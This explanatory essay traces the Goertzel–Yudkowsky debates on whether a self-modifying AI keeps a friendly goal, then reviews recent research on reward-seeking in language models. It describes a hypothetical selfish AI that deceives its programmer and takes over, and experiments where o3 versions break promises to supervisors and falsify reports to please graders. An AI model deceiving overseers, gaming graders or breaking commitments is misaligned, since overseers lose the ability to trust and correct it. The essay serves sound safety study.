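This reply weakens Goertzel's reason for expecting an AI to overturn a Friendliness supergoal, but it doesn't show that the supergoal would last. Yudkowsky's evidence was about goals that humans find useful, which are mostly subgoals. An AI might also keep a goal about people while changing its idea of what is good for them. The yes/no button resembles Goertzel's suggestion of continued contact with humans. Both depend on the AI still giving weight to what people tell it after becoming far more intelligent than they are.

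### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an AI modifies itself 100 times, and each modification has a 99% chance of leaving its goal intact. If the errors are independent, the chance that the goal survives all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the AI catches and repairs 95% of the errors before its next modification, the chance of lasting damage falls from 1% to 0.05% per modification, and the chance that the goal survives all 100 rises to about 95%.

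The table adds a case in which the AI repairs nothing but becomes more careful, so its chance of error halves every ten modifications.

| Modifications | No repair | 95% of errors repaired | Error rate halves every ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% | 82% |

A constant rate of repair only delays damage to the AI's goal, while a falling error rate can protect the goal more or less indefinitely. Yudkowsky's view, according to Goertzel, was roughly the second case. He expected an AI capable of sophisticated self-modification to make so few errors of inference that its notion of Friendliness wouldn't drift. Neither he nor Goertzel thought of the errors as independent, but Goertzel worried that an error would make later ones harder to catch, so the AI's rate of repair would fall just when it needed to repair more.

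They also disagreed about whether an AI with a damaged goal could notice the damage. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too low will repeat the error each time you step on it. To find such an error in its goal, an AI would need an outside check, which could be its programmers or an earlier copy of itself. External reference semantics gives the AI a reason to consult them, but the AI still has to interpret what it finds. It would disagree with the earlier copy whether a change had improved or damaged its understanding of Friendliness, so the disagreement alone would not show which had happened.

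In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described a "flight recorder" that would let people check an AI for themselves. It would record every input to an AI running on fully predictable hardware, so investigators could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment and look for the point when it decided to hide something. He expected that only very well-funded projects could afford this, and suggested frequent snapshots as a cheaper substitute. Either would help people find damage that the AI had missed or hidden, though they would still need to act in time.

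### Later work on preserving goals

In 2004 Yudkowsky made a new proposal for what an AI's goal should refer to, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would try to work out the values on which humanity would converge if people were better informed, more rational and more reflective, and kept revising their values after open discussion. This makes the AI less dependent on its programmers' idea of Friendliness. But the AI has to predict what people would want after such reflection, and if its prediction gradually worsened, that would cause much the same trouble as a drifting notion of Friendliness.

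Goertzel (2008) returned to the problem with some mathematics in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. He defined goal drift as an AGI's gradual move away from its original goals through unintended effects of changes to its code. He treated self-modification as the repeated application of a mathematical function, and suggested that results about repeated random functions might apply. He thought it plausible that some goals people care about could survive, but said he had proved nothing and that it was still unclear how severe the problem was.

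One of his ideas was to give the AI an additional goal that would bias it towards keeping its original one. Nick Tarleton objected in the comments that the AI would use resources to defend its goal system instead of being helpful. He argued that if it foresaw situations that might mislead it into dropping a goal, it could be more careful in them. He also asked why the AI should keep a goal if dropping it was the best way to achieve what the goal was for. These are good objections if the AI judges well. But Goertzel originally worried that its judgement might already be damaged, in which case some protection could be worth the resources.

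Goertzel developed the idea further in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (December 2024), which proposed metagoals, or goals about how a system's other goals may change. Some would keep the top-level goals roughly constant, and others would let them change at a modest pace. He rejected making part of the system unchangeable, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around it and an AGI could persuade or bribe someone to alter that part.

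The metagoals for stability rest on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the function that takes a system from its state before a modification to its state afterwards, and let d measure the distance between two states. If there is a number c below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

for every pair of states x and y, then repeated modification brings the system ever closer to a single state that F leaves unchanged. With c = 0.9, for instance, the effect of a single disturbance would shrink to at most 35% of its original size after ten modifications. Goertzel applied this to probability distributions over a system's possible states, since nobody could predict its exact state.

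This would answer the argument about compounding errors, because errors would fade instead of growing. But somebody would have to show that a real AGI met the condition, and Goertzel only sketched his proofs. The theorem also guarantees the same final state from every starting point. If it applied to the whole system, a cruel AGI and a kind one with the same F would end up with the same goals. Builders would have to get the rule of change right as well as the initial goals.

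Metagoals for gradual change allow more freedom, but many small changes can add up to a large one. Goertzel suggested that a system might let its goals evolve when this seemed safe, and hold them steady when it was uncertain. He did not expect anyone to find a full solution that was both general and realistic. He still considered contact with people important, and thought that AGIs that made their values consistent while working closely with diverse human communities would come fairly close to coherent extrapolated volition.

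### Evidence from training language models

Experiments on language models can inform parts of this dispute by showing how well a general principle guides behaviour and how training changes traits that nobody meant to change. They can't test Yudkowsky's claim that an AI modifying itself would protect its current goals. In training, developers choose what to reward and an algorithm changes the model, which doesn't check each change against its goals before accepting it.

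In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model could learn good behaviour from one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They used models with 175 billion parameters. One model wrote pairs of answers to questions, and another chose the better answer in each pair using a written principle. The researchers used these choices to train a third model to score answers. For comparison, they trained another scoring model using specific principles that discouraged five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation.

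The scoring model trained on the general principle detected these traits nearly as well as the one trained on the specific principles. Kundu and colleagues then used it to train a chat assistant, which was almost as harmless as one trained on a more detailed list of principles and expressed less desire for power. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

The result supports Goertzel's view that particular rules can follow from a general value. But the value was the good of humanity, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's Friendliness than to "create new patterns". The models could also draw on a great deal of human writing to interpret it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model fills in the meaning of such a principle from its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others in ways that are hard to detect before release. Goertzel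 similarly argued in March 2002 that the meaning of Friendliness depends on the rest of the mind.

OpenAI has since tried rewarding specific good traits directly. Its researchers built a set of realistic conversations, in fields such as health, law and engineering, to test whether a model stayed honest, open to correction and concerned for human welfare under pressure. They trained a model on a small amount of this material and found evidence that the good behaviour spread beyond it. Teaching particular virtues may therefore achieve some of what Goertzel wanted from general values.

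Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, described this with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be scored from a model's answers alone, the change in its average level after one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes each of these 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely. The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%, even if the reward was for something else that flattering answers happened to have.

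Soubki and colleagues trained a small, half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the model was rewarded only for correct answers. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and each run had 100 training steps. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. A model that is bad at arithmetic can earn more reward by following suggestions that are right half the time than by guessing among four options.

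Training can cause this kind of change without the model choosing it. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out, training can push a trait in the same direction step after step. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward and doing that. In a simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking also becomes more likely as training becomes more varied.

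*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides some evidence of this in a large model, OpenAI's o3. Researchers took four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

Yudkowsky had warned about an AI that pursues the signal for Friendliness instead of Friendliness itself. These results suggest that ordinary training can push a model toward doing this before it can rewrite itself. If he was also right that a plain goal system would stop changing its goals once it could rewrite itself, an AI trained this way might then protect its goal of pleasing the grader.

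## Whether to build first or work out the theory first

Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about when anyone could settle these questions. Goertzel (2002) expected firm answers only once there were fairly intelligent AIs to experiment on. Yudkowsky thought that a builder with a mistaken theory might get only good results from such experiments until the AI was too powerful to correct.

### Takeoff, language and code

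An AI's builders can watch it, find mistakes and fix them if it takes decades to rise from below human intelligence to far above it. If the rise takes only days, they may have almost no time between the first informative experiment and the last one they control.

In October 2000, when Goertzel pictured AI rising slowly within a human economy, Yudkowsky hoped he would at least agree to "overdesign" for a fast rise. The case for overdesigning doesn't depend on a fast rise being likely, because a design that is safe in a fast rise should usually be safe in a slow one too, while a plan to correct mistakes along the way works only if there is time. But overdesigning delays the work, and Goertzel came to see that delay as a serious drawback.

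On 23 June 2002 they argued about what a young AI would learn first. Goertzel expected it to understand human knowledge well before it could make drastic improvements to its own code. He expected it to pick up unstated ways of thinking by solving problems with people. Mathematics students, for example, learn how to find proofs by reading proofs and asking questions about them, because textbooks contain little on the subject. Programmers learn much of their craft from other people's code.

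Yudkowsky asked what algorithm would extract such patterns from a record of human conversation. He predicted that "nothing will happen" if Goertzel didn't know in advance how this would work. Goertzel replied that he had a fairly detailed idea, which relied on Novamente's general mechanisms for learning procedures.

Yudkowsky expected the AI to understand code first, since it "lives right next to source code" and human language was far more remote. It could run experiments on code very quickly without knowing about the outside world, and find its own solutions using its own concepts. Goertzel answered that programming takes complex inference, which is why most people can't do it, while most of the thinking behind ordinary conversation is simple. His example was a sentence saying that every man has a dog to which every girl likes to give a pet name, a structure that people rarely use in speech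 but programmers use the equivalent of all the time.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed that if Yudkowsky's kind of AI came first, the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller. There would also be less opportunity to carry out Goertzel's plan, since people can't teach much to an AI that rewrites itself before it can follow a conversation.

Language models have mostly developed as Goertzel forecast. They learned English and programming languages from the same collections of human writing, and they could chat fluently before they could reliably write large programs. They picked up methods of proof and programming from examples, much as he had described, though their makers couldn't have predicted which patterns they would learn. But Yudkowsky was right that code is unusually easy to experiment with. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, so companies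 train models on a huge scale by rewarding them for working code.

Neither man forecast how language models would learn and use English. Goertzel expected an AI to learn through interaction in shared environments, but language models learned most of their English by predicting the next piece of text, before they had talked to anyone. He also thought imitating another kind of mind was harder than being one's own, so he expected an AI's English to seem alien until the AI was well past human level, but language models imitated people from the start.

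Both men also assumed that an AI good at programming could improve itself by rewriting its source code. A language model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of learned numbers, and the program that runs them is short by comparison. A model can be an excellent programmer and still be unable to find its own values by reading that program.

Even so, models contribute to AI research by writing software and preparing data. In the o3 experiments described below, a language model wrote the thousands of documents that researchers used to change o3's beliefs, while people wrote and checked the descriptions it worked from. Companies sell each generation of models and use it to help build the next, which looks more like Goertzel's slow rise within an economy than a takeoff within hours. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a hard takeoff would begin once AIs could do this research without people,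 and several years of gradual progress before then are compatible with either view.

### The selfish AI

The fullest version of the argument took place on the AGI list in 2003. Yudkowsky began by summarising Goertzel's view as he understood it. In this summary, programmers would learn about AI morality by raising a young AI, just as the AI would learn morality from them. An informal theory was enough to start with, because the hard part was making AI work at all, and the programmers would learn the rest as they went.

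Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but told Yudkowsky "you've still not come to grips with the extent of my uncertainty". He wasn't at all sure that an informal theory would be enough, and thought it might someday become clear that nobody could proceed safely without a systematic one. But he suspected he would need to understand AGI considerably better before he could see this, and that he could gain that understanding only through experiments. He expected mathematical theory to become really useful only as it developed together with practical work.

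Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was still relying on experience to tell him whether he needed a theory, and that some errors would produce no warning. He gave the example of a programmer who deliberately builds a completely selfish AI, believing that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow only in a straight line.

While the AI is young, it depends on the programmer for most of its information. He tells it that cooperation is in its interest and punishes it when it doesn't cooperate. The AI therefore behaves well for selfish reasons, as the programmer's theory predicts. As it becomes more intelligent, it works out that its intelligence can grow much faster than he thinks, and that a superintelligence would gain more by using the matter people are made of than by trading with them. It also understands deception by now, because the programmer couldn't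 explain why cooperation was in its interest without explaining deception. So it keeps telling him what he expects to hear.

Yudkowsky wrote, "A year later, the solar system is pure computronium" (matter rearranged for computing). He thought it would take much less than a year, and chose that figure only because Goertzel disagreed with him about takeoff. The example therefore depends on the AI understanding its situation before the programmer understands the AI, not on an especially fast takeoff.

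The example works because the programmer's tests can't distinguish a good AI from a selfish one. Suppose a more cautious builder thinks a new AI is equally likely to be safe or selfish, and that a safe AI would always pass a certain test. If a selfish AI would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the builder's confidence that the AI is safe from 50% to 83%. If a selfish AI would pass 99% of the time, a pass raises it to just 50.3%. Goertzel's plan depends on finding tests that a selfish AI would usually fail, and on finding them before the AI is capable enough to pass them anyway.

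Goertzel agreed that a silent failure could clearly happen, but he had read nothing in Yudkowsky's work that supported even a rough estimate of its probability. He also agreed that AI morality was a deep and nonobvious problem, and credited Yudkowsky with demonstrating this. But he denied that any of Yudkowsky's published writings had ruled out a significant chance of getting it right by accident.

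"That is correct," Yudkowsky answered. He based this on unpublished theory that he thought would take at least a book to explain. According to this theory, any moral AI must contain a critical string of information. The string is far too long to arise by chance, so it has to come from existing humans or from an impossibly precise repetition of human evolution. An AI that was badly flawed but at least didn't kill everyone would be almost as hard to build.

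He is certainly right that a long random string is very unlikely to match a particular target. Even at 100 bits, the chance is only about one in 10³⁰. But Goertzel planned to teach an AI human values rather than leave them to chance, partly by rewarding it in the company of happy people, and teaching can pass information from humans to a machine. The argument would apply to Goertzel's plan only if such teaching failed to transfer the critical part. The selfish AI is an example of how it could fail, since that AI learns what people value without coming to value it, but the example doesn't show how often this would happen.

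Yudkowsky suggested that Goertzel treat him as a possible "distant expert", someone who reasons from knowledge that others don't share. Goertzel couldn't check all of Yudkowsky's conclusions, but he could check some and decide how far to trust the rest. The ones he could check were about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that seeks the greatest possible reward with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky had described a task that he said humans could do but a limited version of AIXI could not.

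Earlier in the exchange he had proposed a practice challenge, in which he would try to show that Goertzel's approach to AI morality would lead AIXI to wipe out humanity. He asked whether Goertzel, if he hadn't spotted the problem himself, would then admit that he wasn't ready to build an AI more intelligent than people. Goertzel wouldn't have to stop work on Novamente. Goertzel replied that he hadn't thought hard about AIXI and had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about funding. He thought that missing something about AIXI in a spare moment was little evidence of what his team would miss in a system they knew well.

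AIXI was a good choice in one respect, because it has an exact definition and nobody can defend an intuition about it by promising to add a feature later. But finding a flaw in AIXI would have shown that Yudkowsky was good at finding flaws, which is weaker evidence about how likely Novamente was to go wrong. Goertzel's lack of time was no defence, and Yudkowsky suggested that "I was feeling really tired that day" was one of the most likely epitaphs for the human species.

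By the end, Yudkowsky had explained coherently how experiments could mislead a builder, and had conceded that he hadn't published the case for his much stronger claim. Goertzel had good reason not to accept that claim on trust. But he hadn't explained how he would recognise when experiments were no longer enough, and his own uncertainty made that question more urgent.

### The "Scary Idea"

The two camps still worked together. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Novamente jointly provided OpenCog's first funding, and for a time Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute. He was still one of its advisers when he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). Commenters on his blog had been telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody.

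The Scary Idea, in Goertzel's wording, was that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably bring an involuntary end to the human race. He couldn't find a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from things he had often heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI whose values are only roughly human may soon stop respecting ours.
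3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AGI with no respect for people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they had already changed a great deal and took many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress up to that point to be somewhat gradual. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGIs for destruction.

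He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would need a precise goal, and nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into one. It would also depend on assumptions about physics that scientists might later revise. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might permit such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that a practical AGI would always be somewhat unpredictable.

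Goertzel proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers, game characters and helpers for scientists, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. But later in the same essay he wrote that "the race is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If so, a pause was very unlikely, and the experiments might reveal a danger that nobody would act on.

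Goertzel also thought more people would die if AGI were delayed, because advanced AGI could help cure diseases. Those deaths would be a serious harm and a reason to accept some risk, but they don't resolve the problem in the selfish AI example. How much risk to accept depends on the probabilities, which he and Yudkowsky had been unable to agree on.

Goertzel returned to the subject in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. He complained that the institute's supporters kept telling him about random minds when nobody was proposing to build one. He wanted to give an AGI a human-friendly goal system and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care. When he pointed this out, he said, they retreated to the claim that the risk was above zero and that it was better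 to be safe than sorry. He asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition.

Muehlhauser said he had the same complaint. He acknowledged that the view was common at the institute but said that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write up clear arguments for whatever he believed after working through them.

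This was a fair result for Goertzel, though he had the same difficulty with one of his own beliefs. He suspected that a superintelligence couldn't stay devoted to a goal as stupid as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, but admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. He also told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would "most probably" destroy humanity. Taken literally, that standard would let him continue a project with a 40% chance of killing everyone.

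### Experiments on current models

Researchers can now do something like the experiments Goertzel wanted. The most direct test of the selfish AI problem is the o3 study, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also describe more briefly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model that tries to please its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

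To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers about a world in which the grader rewards some behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they measured

gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it) − (rate when the leadership favours it)

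A positive gap means the model's answers favor the grader. The documents had to describe both parties, because a model given information only about the grader may answer as if everyone else wants the same thing.

Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been easier but less reliable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* includes an example in which GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote code in the style users were said to want.

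In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its assignment without the tool. The researchers ran the task about 300 times for each combination of model and belief. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
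| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the documents, so believing that finishing was rewarded hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that honesty was rewarded lowered the rate to 9%, and a tester who saw only that result might have concluded that the model had learned to keep its word. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

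The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The training run left out safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

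To check the method, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The method therefore detected a difference the researchers had reason to expect, though the size of that difference varied a lot between models.

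Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from other models. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it received. Schoen and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that training meant to make models better behaved carried over to new situations less well when they were more aware of their graders.

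Audits can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic advised caution about the failure rates in one set of its audits because it had deliberately looked for interesting failures. It also warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated.

These findings support Goertzel's belief that people can learn about AI morality by studying systems that aren't yet superhuman. No one in 2003 could have predicted from theory how much more the late version's honesty would depend on the grader than the early version's. But the researchers also needed theory to know what to look for. Others had already described models that behave well in training for reasons of their own, and Yudkowsky's selfish AI was an early example. Without that idea, the researchers would have taken a low rate of broken promises as a good sign.

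The late version of o3 was less secretive than the selfish AI in Yudkowsky's example. It sometimes wrote openly in its reasoning that it was breaking its promise because it expected the grader to reward a finished task. Claude Opus 4.8's unspoken awareness of a grader is closer to the example, though being aware of a grader isn't the same as planning to deceive one.

The method also depends on the model believing the invented documents. The researchers found no clear sign that any of their models doubted the documents. But Yudkowsky's selfish AI became dangerous once it could tell that its programmer's teachings were false, and an AI that capable might recognise that the documents are false too.
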